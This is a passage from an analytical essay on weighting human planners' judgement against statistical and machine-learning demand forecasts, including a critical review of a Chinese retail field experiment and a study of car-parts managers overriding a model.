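| More random demand, noisier planner | 16 | 6 | 12 | 17.1 | 20 | 0.20 | 16.9 |
| More that only the planner knows | 8 | 12 | 6 | 14.4 | 10 | 0.80 | 9.6 |

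The last three products are all harder for the model to predict than the first, but the planner's weight stays at 0.5 for one, falls to 0.2 for another and rises to 0.8 for the last. High uncertainty alone is therefore not enough to set the weight. Randomness still affects whether the planner's time is well spent, because a weight of 0.5 cuts the model's error by 9 per cent for the steady product but by only 3 per cent for the more random one.

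What forecasters know may explain why findings about variable demand seem to conflict. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews a study in which experienced warehouse planners did about as well as a statistical method on steady series and better on highly variable ones. It also describes an experiment in which MBA and PhD students forecast artificial series whose level sometimes shifted. The students detected the shifts more slowly than exponential smoothing did and also extrapolated from random noise. They had only the numbers, while the planners may have known why demand moved. Another study in the review supports this explanation, since practitioners who knew the particular products forecast significantly better, but knowledge of the industry alone did not help.

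The forecast horizon also affects the weight only through these quantities. U usually grows with the horizon because more can happen in thirteen weeks than in two, but that alone doesn't change the weight. The planner's information may also become outdated. If P falls from 6 to 3 while N stays at 6, her weight drops from 0.5 to 0.2. But if her information is the shop's promotion calendar for the next quarter, she may know more about week thirteen than about week two, and then her weight should rise with the horizon.

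A weight calculated over all weeks is also wrong for the unusual ones. Suppose promotions typically raise orders by 40 cases, the model has no record of a promotion she knows about, and her estimates of such effects are typically off by 10 cases. The same formula gives 1,600 / 1,700, or 0.94, so she should add nearly all of her estimate. If the promotion is already in the model's data, P is zero and she should add nothing, since her adjustment would count the promotion twice.

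### When the person sees the model's forecast first

The planner at the start of this section formed her view before she looked at the model's. Most planners start with the model's number on the screen and are likely to move too little from it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*.

Suppose the planner's error would be 12 cases if she forecast alone, the model's error is 10, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.2. If she sees the model's forecast first and settles halfway between it and her own, her error falls to 8.5. But the correlation rises to 0.73, because her forecast now includes half of the model's error. If the company then averages her forecast with the model's, her own judgement gets a weight of only a quarter, although the company thinks it has given her half.

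If she always moved exactly halfway, this would not harm a company that used the formula. The formula would give her revised forecast a weight of 0.78, which comes to 0.39 on her original opinion, as before. But people are less consistent than that, and no single weight can correct for a planner who anchors heavily in some weeks and lightly in others. Worse, 140 may look so reasonable that she never asks herself what might make it wrong, and her private information never reaches the forecast.

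People do not always anchor on the model's forecast as this arithmetic requires. In an experiment by Lawrence and O'Connor (1995), which Feddersen reviews, participants moved too far from a statistical forecast, which would add noise instead of correlation. Franses and Legerstee, in *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, cite research suggesting that some experts use the model's forecast as an input and others ignore it. A company can find out which of these its planners do by calculating r for each one. *Human judgment* recommends that several people forecasting the same thing work independently before anyone averages their numbers, and the same reasoning applies to a person and a model.

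### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A company has to estimate the formula's inputs, s, h and r, from its past forecasts, and it often has only a few. Economists have repeatedly found that a simple average of several forecasts is at least as accurate as a combination with carefully estimated weights. Stock and Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004.

Part of the explanation is that near the best weight, the exact number hardly matters. In the second row of the first table, using 0.5 instead of 0.32 raises the error only from 9.3 to 9.5. In general, a wrong weight adds this much to the variance of the combined error:

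(weight used − best weight)² × variance of the gap between the forecasts

Equal weights are off by a fixed amount, here 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. An estimated weight is off by a random amount, because a few lucky or unlucky weeks can move it a long way. Claeskens and colleagues show that when the weight is independent of the forecasts, its variance adds to the combined error after being multiplied by the variance of the gap. They also show that when a company estimates the weights from the same data as the forecasts, the combination can be biased even if both forecasts are unbiased, and may fail to improve on either of them.

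The planner's company would need about 22 past forecasts before it should expect an estimated weight to do better than equal weights. That is when the standard error of the estimated weight falls to 0.18. By the usual formula for the precision of a regression slope, the standard error in this example is about 0.84/√n, where n is the number of past forecasts. Collecting 22 weekly results takes five months, and collecting 22 monthly ones takes almost two years. Forecasts thirteen weeks ahead take longer, because those made in neighbouring weeks cover mostly the same events and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Collecting 22 that do not overlap would take more than five years. By then the best weight may have changed, which *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) gives as another reason for the unstable performance of estimated weights.

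A company can compromise between estimating everything and estimating nothing by ignoring the correlation and using only the size of each forecaster's errors. Claeskens and colleagues report that Smith and Wallis recommended this in 2009 for anyone who does estimate weights. The person's weight is then s² / (s² + h²), which is 0.41 when the model's error is 10 and the person's is 12. The company has fewer quantities to get wrong, but this formula always gives both forecasters some weight. With errors of 10 and 20 and a correlation of 0.5, it gives the person a weight of 0.2 when she deserves none, and the combined error is 10.6 instead of the model's 10.

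Equal weights carry the same risk in a stronger form, as the last two rows of the first table show. They beat the model alone only if

h² + 2rsh < 3s²

If the person's and the model's errors have a correlation of 0.5, equal weighting beats the model alone as long as the person's typical error is less than 1.3 times the model's. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 1.05. A company with even a dozen results can usually tell whether its planner is far over the limit, although it could not tell whether the best weight is 0.32 or 0.5.

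Some econometricians think the puzzle has more to do with method than with averages. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual way of producing combinations leaves tests too weak to detect when a sophisticated one is better, and that more efficient estimation, where it is feasible, avoids the problem. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* adjusts for errors that persist, so that a forecast that was too low last month is likely to be too low again. This correction made optimal weights competitive where they had performed poorly. Both papers give a company with a long record good reason to estimate its weights properly, but they don't help a company with eight months of data on a new shampoo.

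### "50% model + 50% manager"

The best-known case for weighting people and models equally is Blattberg and Hoch's 1990 paper *Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager*. They studied five business forecasting situations, each in a different company, using a simple statistical model and forecasts from the company's own managers. According to *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products*, one of the five was catalogue fashion, where buyers predict how much of each garment customers will order.

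Blattberg and Hoch measured accuracy by R², the share of the variance in outcomes that a forecast explains. In every company, a combination of model and manager beat either one alone. On average, it raised R² by 0.09, or 16 per cent, over the better of the two, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. They cross-validated these results by testing the combinations on data they had not used to fit them. Feddersen adds that the managers' forecasts explained on average 25 per cent of the variance the models had left unexplained. Removing a quarter of the unexplained variance reduces the typical error by about 13 per cent.

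These gains come from combining forecasts in general, so they don't measure the effect of the 50/50 weights specifically. But the data were favourable to equal weights. In the Bates–Granger formula, w is exactly one half when s equals h, whatever the correlation (short of 1). The managers and models in these companies had comparable R², so their errors were of similar size. The managers also made their own forecasts instead of editing the model's. However, R² from a fitted regression doesn't measure constant bias, because the intercept absorbs it. A manager who always forecasts 12 cases too high keeps the same R², but in a plain average she would push every forecast up by 6. Equal weights therefore suit two unbiased forecasters of about equal skill who each know things the other does not.

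The closest later test, *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009, published in a journal in 2011), had more mixed results than its average suggests. Franses and Legerstee obtained a Dutch pharmaceutical company's monthly sales forecasts for October 2004 to October 2006. Software at headquarters used only past sales to forecast one to twelve months ahead. About fifty local experts in 37 countries received these forecasts before making their own. For each country and horizon, Franses and Legerstee tried weights on the model's forecast from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the lowest error.

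The best weight on the model averaged between 0.49 and 0.55 at every horizon, close to Blattberg and Hoch's rule, but it varied widely between individual experts. In one country it was at least 0.9 at all twelve horizons. In another it was zero for the first five months but 0.85 a year ahead, and in a third it fell from 0.65 at one month to 0.25 at twelve. A company that set the weight from the horizon alone would have been wrong about at least one of the last two countries.

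Franses and Legerstee found that a mixture of the model's and the expert's forecasts beat both the pure model and the pure expert in 89 per cent of the 444 combinations of country and horizon. That figure overstates the benefit of mixing, because they chose each weight and judged it on the same data. The chosen weight could never do worse there than the model or the expert, since the 21 candidates included 0 and 1, which use only one of the two forecasts. Their results show that the average expert deserved about half the weight, but not how well a fixed 50/50 rule would have predicted new sales.

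They also found *bracketing*, where the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of actual sales, about 27 per cent of the time. Independent, unbiased errors would produce 50 per cent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 27 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66, which is high, as expected when the experts had seen the model's forecasts. At that correlation, equal weighting beats the model alone only if the expert's typical error is less than about 1.2 times the model's. At horizons of one to five months and eleven to twelve months, the best weights were closer to one half in countries with more bracketing.

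When people have already adjusted the model's forecast, averaging the original and adjusted forecasts halves their changes. Independent evidence suggests that this is often about right. Franses and Legerstee (2007), in *Does experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts contribute to forecast quality?*, found that forecasts were about equally good with and without the experts' adjustments, and found strong evidence that experts gave their own contribution too much weight.

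The gain from averaging a model's forecast with an expert's may not come from the expert's intuition. Franses (2011), in *Averaging model forecasts and expert forecasts*, divides an expert's forecast into a part that an equation can reproduce and an unobserved part, which is the intuition. His 1,221 cases support the view that averaging works when the reproducible part dominates. If so, a company could get some of the benefit by adding a second model that imitates its expert, without needing a new forecast from her every month.

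*Combining expert-adjusted forecasts* (Van Dijk and Franses, 2019) shows that a combination of several expert-adjusted forecasts can beat a combination of the underlying model forecasts, even when no single expert improves on the corresponding model. The algebra above suggests why. In the third row of the second table, the planner's noise is twice her private information and her weight is 0.2. If four planners share the same information but have independent noise, averaging their forecasts halves the noise to 6, and the group deserves a weight of 0.5.

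Later work therefore supports equal weighting as a starting point for a company that has little or no record of its planner's forecasts and no sign that she is much less accurate than the model. It does not support keeping equal weights permanently for every planner. If the model forecasts 140 and the planner forecasts 170, the company would start with 155 and keep both original forecasts so that it can calculate a better weight later.

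## A retail experiment on involvement, uncertainty and horizon

The formula in the previous section weighs the planner's information that the model lacks against the noise she adds. Her company still has to find out whether she is noisier about new products than old ones, and whether her knowledge is worth more two weeks ahead or thirteen. Revilla and colleagues addressed both questions in a field experiment. They gave forecasters access to none, two or all six steps of a working forecasting process, and compared errors for new and established products at a short and a long horizon.

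The researchers took the two dimensions from *Systemic Oversimplification Limits the Potential for Human-AI Partnership* (Metcalfe, Perelman and colleagues, 2021), which they credit with the idea that human capability varies with a task's uncertainty and time horizon. That paper discusses partnerships between people and AI in general, while the experiment applies its idea to one kind of prediction that anyone can check against actual orders.

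### The products and the forecasters

The supplier is a multinational consumer-goods company with annual revenue of more than $70 billion, and the customer is one of China's largest online retailers. Revilla and colleagues describe the 1,888 products in the experiment as the retailer's whole portfolio. About 27 per cent were new, meaning the supplier had launched them less than six months before the forecast. The researchers randomly assigned 873 products to automation, 746 to adjustable automation and 269 to augmentation, and kept each product in its group for 50 weeks. They capped the augmentation group's size because its forecasters had to take part in all six steps for every product.

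The fifteen forecasters in the study each had more than four years' experience forecasting for online retail and specialised in particular product categories. They knew that the company recorded their changes in order to improve the system, but nobody told them about the three groups or the purpose of the study. They could ask colleagues for information the system might not have, such as a new display, a change in production, or another important customer who would get priority if stock ran short.

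### The model and the points of access

The forecasting system combined a statistical method called ARIMA with a *multilayer perceptron*, a neural network that passes its inputs through successive layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds them up and sends a transformed total to the next layer. During training, the software compares the network's output with the actual outcome, then works back through the layers and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

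ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average, and the Box–Jenkins model in Bates and Granger's airline data belongs to the same family. A simple version predicts the next change in a series from the last change and the last forecast error:

next change = φ × last change + θ × last error

Suppose φ is 0.5 and θ is 0.25, and orders rose from 100 cases to 110 last week, when the forecast was 106. The last change is 10 and the last error (here, actual minus forecast) is 4, so the predicted next change is 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 6 and the new forecast is 116 cases. Revilla and colleagues report that the supplier's system used other inputs besides past orders, including the supplier's own forecast, the retailer's forecast and scheduled promotions.

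*Human-Machine Teaming for Intelligent Demand Planning* (Ma, 2020), an MIT master's thesis by one of the article's co-authors, gives the arithmetic. The system estimates the retailer's share of national demand and multiplies the supplier's national forecast by it. It then takes a weighted sum of the result and the retailer's own forecast, and adds a fixed adjustment. For example, if the national forecast is 2,000 cases and the retailer's share is 6 per cent, the supplier's figure is 120 cases. If the retailer expects 160, a weight of three quarters on the supplier's figure and one quarter on the retailer's gives 130 before the adjustment.

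Under adjustable automation, a forecaster who raised the share to 7 per cent would raise the final figure from 130 to 145, and one who weighted the two forecasts equally would raise it to 140. Augmentation also let forecasters change the remaining steps, but according to Ma, they rarely needed to correct product codes, and they changed the converted forecast only around the one or two biggest promotion days of the year. The important additions were probably the ability to edit the finished thirteen-week forecast and to overrule a preliminary screen, which discarded the retailer's forecast for any product if the retailer's past forecasts for it had been below 50 per cent or above 150 per cent of actual orders.

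The extra access also let a forecaster act on the same belief twice. If she raises the share by 10 per cent because she expects a good launch and later raises the finished forecast by 10 per cent for the same reason, the supplier's part of the forecast goes up by 21 per cent. Nobody has shown that this happened in the experiment, but it is one way that access to more steps could make a forecast worse, even if each change looks modest.

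### The errors

For week 50, Revilla and colleagues estimated what the average error would have been if every product of a given kind had been in each group in turn. One statistical model used price, turnover, segment and category to estimate each product's chance of being in its group, so that products unlikely to be in their group could count for more. Another predicted the error from the same characteristics. The combined estimate is reliable if either model is right. Simple averages would have been comparable if the groups had been purely random, so the adjustment mainly corrects chance imbalances and any that the cap introduced.

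The table gives these average errors as proportions of actual orders, with standard errors in brackets. An error of 0.81 means 81 per cent.

| Products and horizon | Automation | Adjustable automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, two weeks | 0.81 (0.09) | 1.00 (0.17) | 1.99 (0.50) |
| New, thirteen weeks | 1.05 (0.07) | 0.92 (0.05) | 2.23 (0.39) |
| Established, two weeks | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.31 (0.03) | 0.55 (0.08) |
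| Established, thirteen weeks | 1.59 (0.09) | 1.35 (0.08) | 0.78 (0.06) |

Augmentation had the highest error for new products at both horizons and the lowest for established products at thirteen weeks. Adjustable automation had the lowest error in two of the four rows.

These products were very hard to forecast. Predicting zero orders for every product would give a mean absolute percentage error of 100 per cent. For new products two weeks ahead, adjustable automation did no better than that, and automation did only a little better. Forecasts that are too low can't produce a percentage error above 100, so the 199 per cent error under augmentation must include some forecasts that were far too high. The forecasters may have been too optimistic about new launches.

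The article reports the effect of moving a product from one group to another as a proportional change. For established products at thirteen weeks, moving from automation to augmentation lowers the error from 1.59 to 0.78. The proportional change is 0.78/1.59 − 1 = −0.51, a reduction of 51 per cent, whereas the simple difference is −0.81. The other effects match the same formula, apart from small rounding differences, and the code in Ma's thesis performs the same division.

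| Products and horizon | Adjustable automation against automation | Augmentation against automation | Augmentation against adjustable automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, two weeks | +0.25 (0.24) | +1.47 (0.66), p < 0.05 | +0.98 (0.59), p < 0.10 |
| New, thirteen weeks | −0.12 (0.07) | +1.13 (0.39), p < 0.01 | +1.41 (0.44), p < 0.01 |
| Established, two weeks | −0.39 (0.06), p < 0.01 | +0.10 (0.17) | +0.81 (0.31), p < 0.01 |
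| Established, thirteen weeks | −0.15 (0.07), p < 0.05 | −0.51 (0.05), p < 0.01 | −0.42 (0.05) |

The size of the harm to new products is very uncertain. If the augmentation group had a proportional share of the new products, it contained only about 73. Judging by the standard error, augmentation raised their two-week forecast error by between 18 and 276 per cent. The benefit for established products at thirteen weeks is estimated much more precisely, with a 95 per cent interval from 41 to 61 per cent.

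### The rule and the reasons for it

Revilla and colleagues conclude that people should intervene most when the horizon is long and uncertainty is low, least when the horizon is short and uncertainty is high, and moderately in the other two cases. The planner would therefore have full access to the thirteen-week forecast of an established shampoo but could not change the two-week forecast of a new one. She could change the share and the weights for the two-week forecast of the established shampoo and the thirteen-week forecast of the new one.

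They explain the result for new products by people's tendency to see patterns in short, noisy series where none exist and to give too much weight to the latest figures. A model also has little history to learn from, but it can draw on related products and test many possible forecasts against each other. With established products, the model handles trends and seasons, so the forecaster can focus on what the history doesn't show, such as a change in a competitor's range. In the previous section's terms, judgement noise is larger for new products, and private information matters more for established ones.

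Research cited in the paper shows that, at short horizons, people overreact or underreact to recent signals and make small, unhelpful adjustments to a model's output because they want to tinker. At longer horizons, people rely more on the long-run average and on what they know about a product's life cycle, so they are less distracted by last week's orders.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. The article does not report how often forecasters changed a forecast, by how much, or what they knew when they did. The researchers varied only how many steps forecasters could change, so the experiment gives little evidence about how much weight a forecaster's judgement should get.

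The tinkering explanation also fits poorly with the results for established products, where access to two steps cut the two-week error by 39 per cent. If small, needless adjustments were the main problem at short horizons, that access should have raised the error.

### How far the results support the rule

The rule picks the group with the lowest average error in all four rows of the first table. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because Revilla and colleagues drew up the rule after seeing the results, and some of it differs from what they predicted.

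The experiment tested four hypotheses. More intervention would reduce accuracy for new products and improve it for established ones. At short horizons, automation would be best. At long horizons, augmentation would be best for established products and worst for new ones. None of these predicts that adjustable automation would be best anywhere, so the part of the rule that recommends moderate involvement came from the data. Two of the hypotheses also conflict for established products at two weeks, since one implies that more intervention is better and the other that none is best. In that case, adjustable automation did better than either extreme.

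The results best matched the hypothesis about long horizons. As expected, augmentation had the lowest thirteen-week error for established products and the highest for new ones. The article also reports support for the hypotheses about new and established products, but some results for each departed from the predicted pattern. For new products at thirteen weeks, adjustable automation had a slightly lower error than automation. For established products at two weeks, augmentation was no better than automation and clearly worse than adjustable automation.

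The experiment gives little basis for choosing between automation and adjustable automation for new products. Adjustable automation was 25 per cent worse at two weeks and 12 per cent better at thirteen, but neither difference is statistically significant. So the results support keeping forecasters out of most steps for new products, but they don't justify involving them in two steps at a thirteen-week horizon and in none at a two-week horizon. Almost all the evidence that the horizon matters comes from established products, where augmentation had no benefit at two weeks but a large one at thirteen.

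Another possible reason for that large benefit is that forecasters had more to correct, whatever the product's age or the horizon. The automated system's thirteen-week error was 1.59 for established products, which are supposed to be easier to forecast, and only 1.05 for new ones. Augmentation helped most where the system's error was highest. This would also agree with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI did better when the AI alone performed worse than the people alone.

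Some of the article's text contradicts its tables. In discussing the third hypothesis, it says that the two-week error for established products got worse under adjustable automation, but the table shows it falling from 0.50 to 0.31. It also says that moving towards automation reduced the thirteen-week error for these products, but the table shows an increase. The numbers in the tables are consistent with one another, so the text is probably wrong about the direction.

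The significance markings are less reliable, so it makes more sense to judge the results by the estimates and standard errors. The article marks the effects of −0.12 and −0.15 in the second table as different at the 1 per cent level, although the gap is only 0.03 and its standard error is about 0.10. The effect of −0.42 has no marking, although it is more than eight times its standard error.

### What the horizons and ages measured

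A larger problem is that error was measured differently at the two horizons. The two-week figure is a mean absolute percentage error, for which zero is perfect. The thirteen-week figure is what the company calls *layout accuracy*, which Ma describes as a ratio that equals 100 per cent when the forecast matches demand, and is higher when the forecast is too high and lower when it is too low. The article also says that the figure can be above or below 100 per cent, but treats every decrease as an improvement.

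If the thirteen-week figures are ratios, they have a different meaning:

| Thirteen-week forecasts | Automation | Adjustable automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products | 5% too high | 8% too low | 123% too high |
| Established products | 59% too high | 35% too high | 22% too low |

Augmentation would still come closest to the perfect ratio of 1 for established products and be furthest from it for new ones. But automation would come slightly closer than adjustable automation for new products, which removes one of the two cases for moderate intervention. The reported 51 per cent reduction would no longer measure the reduction in error, because the ratio falls from 1.59 to 0.78, passing 1 on the way.

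Forecasts that are too high cancel those that are too low in an average ratio, so it measures bias rather than accuracy. On this reading, augmentation made the established products' forecasts less biased on average, but the published figures don't show whether it made the typical forecast more accurate.

The experiment may not have compared two forecast horizons. The article describes forecasts made two and thirteen weeks ahead, but Ma says that the company calculated one measure from the "most recent 2 weeks' results" and the other from the most recent thirteen. The company could have been scoring the same kind of forecast over two periods. A forecast made one week ahead could then count towards both figures, and the difference between them would not show whether people are better at forecasting further ahead. The article's description may still be right, because the company's system did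 produce forecasts for each of the next thirteen weeks, but the two accounts need reconciling before anyone uses the result to set a rule about horizons.

Product age is also a rough measure of uncertainty, because it mostly captures a lack of history and misses other sources of uncertainty. A new size of a familiar shampoo may be easy to predict, and frequent promotions may make an established shampoo hard to predict.

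The article does not make clear when the researchers measured the age of the new products. It says that each product stayed in its group for all 50 weeks, but a product that was less than six months old when the company made a forecast for week 50 can't have been on sale at the start. If the researchers measured age at the start instead, their new products had nearly a year of sales history by the week they analysed.

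### One week, one company

Week 50 ended in April 2020, so a forecast made thirteen weeks earlier dates from January, around the time Wuhan went into lockdown. All three groups went through this highly unusual period for Chinese retail, so the pandemic doesn't make the comparison between them unfair, but it may well have changed the result. Forecasters may have had an advantage because they could see shops and roads closing while the model had no similar period in its data, or they may have relied on experience that no longer applied. Revilla and colleagues discuss the pandemic as a situation in which to apply their findings, and suggest that forecasters often did badly in it, but they don't consider how it may have affected their own results.

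If augmentation had roughly halved the thirteen-week figure for established products in most of the other 49 weeks, it would matter much less that week 50 was unusual. Results from those weeks could also have shown whether forecasters improved with practice. Revilla and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how people and the model learn from each other over time.

In a single week, 1,888 products also provide less evidence than their number suggests. A lockdown or a large promotion affects many products at once, and a forecaster who is too optimistic about one product is probably too optimistic about the whole category. Nearly half of the products belonged to one category. The sample code in Ma's thesis does not account for products that share a forecaster, and if the article's analysis did not either, its standard errors are likely too small.

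The cap on augmentation is harmless if the researchers chose at random which products to leave out. The article doesn't explain how they chose, and its adjustments cover only the characteristics it lists. The cap also makes it hard to predict what would happen if a company extended augmentation to more products. Each forecaster had an average of about 18 products with all six steps open and 50 with two steps open. If augmentation covered every product, each forecaster would have about 126 and would presumably give each one less attention.

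Revilla and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited to one supplier, one retailer and one forecasting system. Neither half of their rule holds everywhere, since other retail studies have found judgement useful for products with limited history, and people's advantage in forecasting company earnings is at short horizons.

### The same project in 2020

Ma's thesis was an earlier analysis of the same project, so its agreement with the article is not a replication. The thesis included a fourth group of 1,281 records, for which planners used the company's old manual process. The other three groups had 873, 746 and 288 records. The first two counts match the article's, and the third is 19 higher.

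Ma counts each product separately at each distribution centre. If the article uses the same records, its 1,888 "products" include some products more than once. The article also gives the same average price and turnover for its 1,888 products as the thesis gives for 3,188 records, so those averages probably describe the larger sample.

The thesis does not separate new products from established ones. These are its overall results:

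| | Manual | Automation | Adjustable automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week error | 1.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Thirteen-week figure | 3.04 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| Retailer's stock (units) | 1,277 | 511 | 381 | 680 |

All three newer processes did far better than the manual one, but machine learning may not be the only reason. Unlike the manual process, they also had the retailer's forecasts, which Ma names as a possible cause of the improvement.

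The differences between the three newer processes are much smaller, and none is statistically significant at thirteen weeks, whereas the article reports large effects. These results can both be true because an average over all products hides opposing effects. Weighting the article's results by the shares of new and established products gives thirteen-week figures of about 1.44, 1.23 and 1.17. The automation figure matches the thesis, but the other two are lower than the thesis's figures, so the change in analysis did more than split the same averages by product age.

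Ma concludes that adjustable automation was best overall, mainly because of its effect on stock. Compared with automation, the retailer held 25 per cent less stock under adjustable automation and 33 per cent more under augmentation. This suggests that giving people access to every step can raise costs for a company that pays for storage. The thesis attributes the poor results of augmentation to heavy overriding, but neither it nor the article reports how much overriding took place.

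The thesis contains mistakes. Its abstract gives the improvement of adjustable automation over the manual process as 53 per cent for the short term and 64 per cent for the long term, but its results give 64 per cent for the short term and 53 per cent for the long term. It also reports that augmentation raised the two-week error by 4 per cent compared with adjustable automation, but the errors of 0.82 and 0.60 imply an increase of about 37 per cent.

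Ma divided the products by how quickly they sold rather than by age. For slow-selling products, adjustable automation had a two-week error of 0.22, 44 per cent lower than the 0.39 for automation. For fast-selling products it made no significant difference. Ma suggests that the forecasters helped because planners know about promotions in the near future, while the model learns only from historical data. However, the article lists scheduled promotions among the model's inputs. If the article is right, the model had the promotion calendar too, so knowledge of the calendar cannot explain why the forecasters helped.

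That disagreement matters to any company that wants to copy the arrangement, because how much weight to give a planner's knowledge of a promotion depends on whether the model already has that information. She can't learn this from the shampoo's age or the number of steps she can change. For an established shampoo, her company has reasonable grounds to let her change the share and the weights in the two-week forecast, and to try full access at thirteen weeks while keeping the model's original forecast for comparison. For a new one, it should have evidence from its own products before it lets her change every step.

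## Identifying the kind of uncertainty

Revilla and colleagues used a product's age as their measure of uncertainty. The planner can be more precise because her company has a record of the model's past errors. Suppose the model's forecast for one shampoo was 30 cases too low last month. The error could be random variation, the model may have had too little history to learn from, someone may have forgotten to enter a promotion, or the market may have changed. It makes sense to check these explanations in that order, because company records are enough to check the first two, while checking the others requires finding out what happened.

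### What each source does to the errors

The table below applies the combination formula to invented products. The first three columns of numbers show typical sizes, in cases. The first is for what neither the planner nor the model can foresee, the second is for what only the planner knows, and the third is for the noise in her judgement.

| Source of uncertainty | Nobody can foresee | Only the planner knows | Judgement noise | Model's error | Planner's error | Correlation | Planner's weight |
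|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 16 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 17.1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Short history, planner knows similar products | 8 | 12 | 10 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Short history, planner sees only the same few weeks | 14.4 | 0 | 10 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Missing information | 8 | 20 | 6 | 21.5 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Changed environment, first weeks | 16 | 16 | 10 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
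| Changed environment, months later | 12 | 4 | 12 | 12.6 | 17.0 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

The size of the model's error is again a poor guide to how much weight the planner's forecast should get. The error is 14.4 cases in both short-history rows, but her forecast should get more than half the weight in one and none in the other. The correlation is more informative because it is highest when she and the model miss the same things.

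She can calculate that correlation only if the company has kept her forecasts alongside the model's. Otherwise she has to work from the pattern of the model's errors.

### Ruling out random variation

Random errors average about zero, don't stay positive or negative for long and don't cluster around events. A simple check is the correlation between each week's error and the next week's. With *n* random errors, this correlation should usually be within about 2/√n of zero, which is 0.4 for 25 weeks. The check works better on one-week-ahead forecasts, if the planner has them, because thirteen-week forecasts overlap, which makes their errors correlated even when nothing is wrong with the model.

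For products that sell in small numbers, the planner can also estimate how large the random errors should be. If customers buy independently, the standard deviation of weekly sales is the square root of the average. Weekly sales of a product that averages four units will typically differ from that average by two. A car part that averages one sale a year in a given shop will not sell at all in 37 per cent of years and will sell at least twice in 26 per cent, and nobody can tell in advance which years those will be. If the model's errors are close to this minimum and have no pattern, the planner should leave its forecasts alone.

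People find it hard to identify which kind of uncertainty they face. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (2011), Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen asked people to forecast artificial series with two kinds of random shock: temporary shocks, which affected one period, and permanent shocks, which changed the level of demand in all later periods. *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”* (Katok, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) describes six versions of the task, combining temporary shocks of 10 or 40 with permanent shocks of 0, 10 or 40.

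The best forecast in such a series moves part of the way from the last forecast towards the last outcome. If the typical temporary shock is *n* and the typical permanent one is *c*, the standard formula for the share is

share of the last error to correct = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4n²/c²))

Once the forecaster has learned the starting level, this gives:

| | No permanent shocks | Permanent shocks of 10 | Permanent shocks of 40 |
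|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary shocks of 10 | 0% | 62% | 94% |
| Temporary shocks of 40 | 0% | 22% | 62% |

Suppose a forecaster predicted 100 and the outcome was 120. In the top left case she should stay at 100, and in the top right she should move to about 119. Someone who always goes halfway, to 110, overreacts in the first case and underreacts in the second. Kremer and his co-authors found that people overreacted to errors in relatively stable environments and underreacted in relatively unstable ones. They call this *system neglect* because people focus on the latest error and neglect the system that produced it. The misjudgement reduced accuracy more in stable environments, where the planner would do best to leave the model alone. So the planner's sense that demand "has moved" is weak evidence of a change.

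Dietvorst and Bharti give another reason to distrust the urge to intervene. In nine studies, reported in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (2020), people were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. They suggest that the first few units of error bother people much more than the same number added to an already large error. People therefore like a method that is occasionally almost perfect, even if it is worse on average.

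For example, a model might always miss by 20 cases, while a planner's own judgement is exactly right one week in four and misses by 28 in the other three, for an average miss of 21. If her dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error (a curve chosen for illustration, though any similar one would do), it averages 4.5 with the model and 4.0 with her own judgement. She would prefer her own judgement although it is slightly less accurate. People may therefore be keenest to override a model when random variation is high and they have least to add, so a rise in overrides doesn't show that planners have learned something.

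### Short history and the car-parts managers

If the errors are larger than random variation can explain, the planner should look at how much history the model had. Her company can compare the model's errors on older products at two months and at fourteen months after launch. If the errors were much smaller at fourteen months, the model was short of data at two. If they stayed the same, waiting for more data probably won't help with the new product.

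Accounting researchers Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker, Isabella Grabner and Karen Sedatole studied whether people can fill that gap at a large US car-parts retailer. The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average shop can stock only about 25,000, they explain in the FM magazine article *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. A model picks the parts most likely to sell in each of thousands of shops, and a handful of managers can override its recommendations. In a 2022 conference abstract, *(When) Does Human Intervention in Predictive Analytics Judgments Help Or Hurt?*, the team reported that managers could take advantage of the model's weaknesses when history was limited or the environment uncertain. Managers were better than the model at anticipating changes in a part's chance of selling.

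The odds that a manager would override a recommendation were 10 per cent higher for a brand-new part than for one five years old, and 5.71 per cent higher for parts with volatile demand than for steadier ones. These figures measure how often managers intervened and don't show whether they did it well. The differences are also small. Managers overrode 48 per cent of recommendations in the product category studied, and raising the odds by 10 per cent would bring that to about 50 per cent.

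Managers' overall record in that category was poor. The researchers judged 53 per cent of decisions to be right, meaning that the manager either left a good recommendation alone or changed a bad one in the appropriate direction. In about 10 per cent of cases, the manager failed to make a change that could have helped. In 38 per cent, the manager overrode the model when doing so was probably a mistake. Only about 10 of every 48 overrides were right.

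If the model was right in all the cases where managers should have left it alone, following it every time would have given about 80 per cent right decisions instead of 53. The managers corrected about half of its mistakes but spoiled nearly half of its right answers. To improve on a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, a person must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The 80 per cent is an upper estimate, because some of the bad overrides may have replaced one wrong answer with another. Still, letting managers override any prediction probably did harm here, even if they did better with new and volatile parts.

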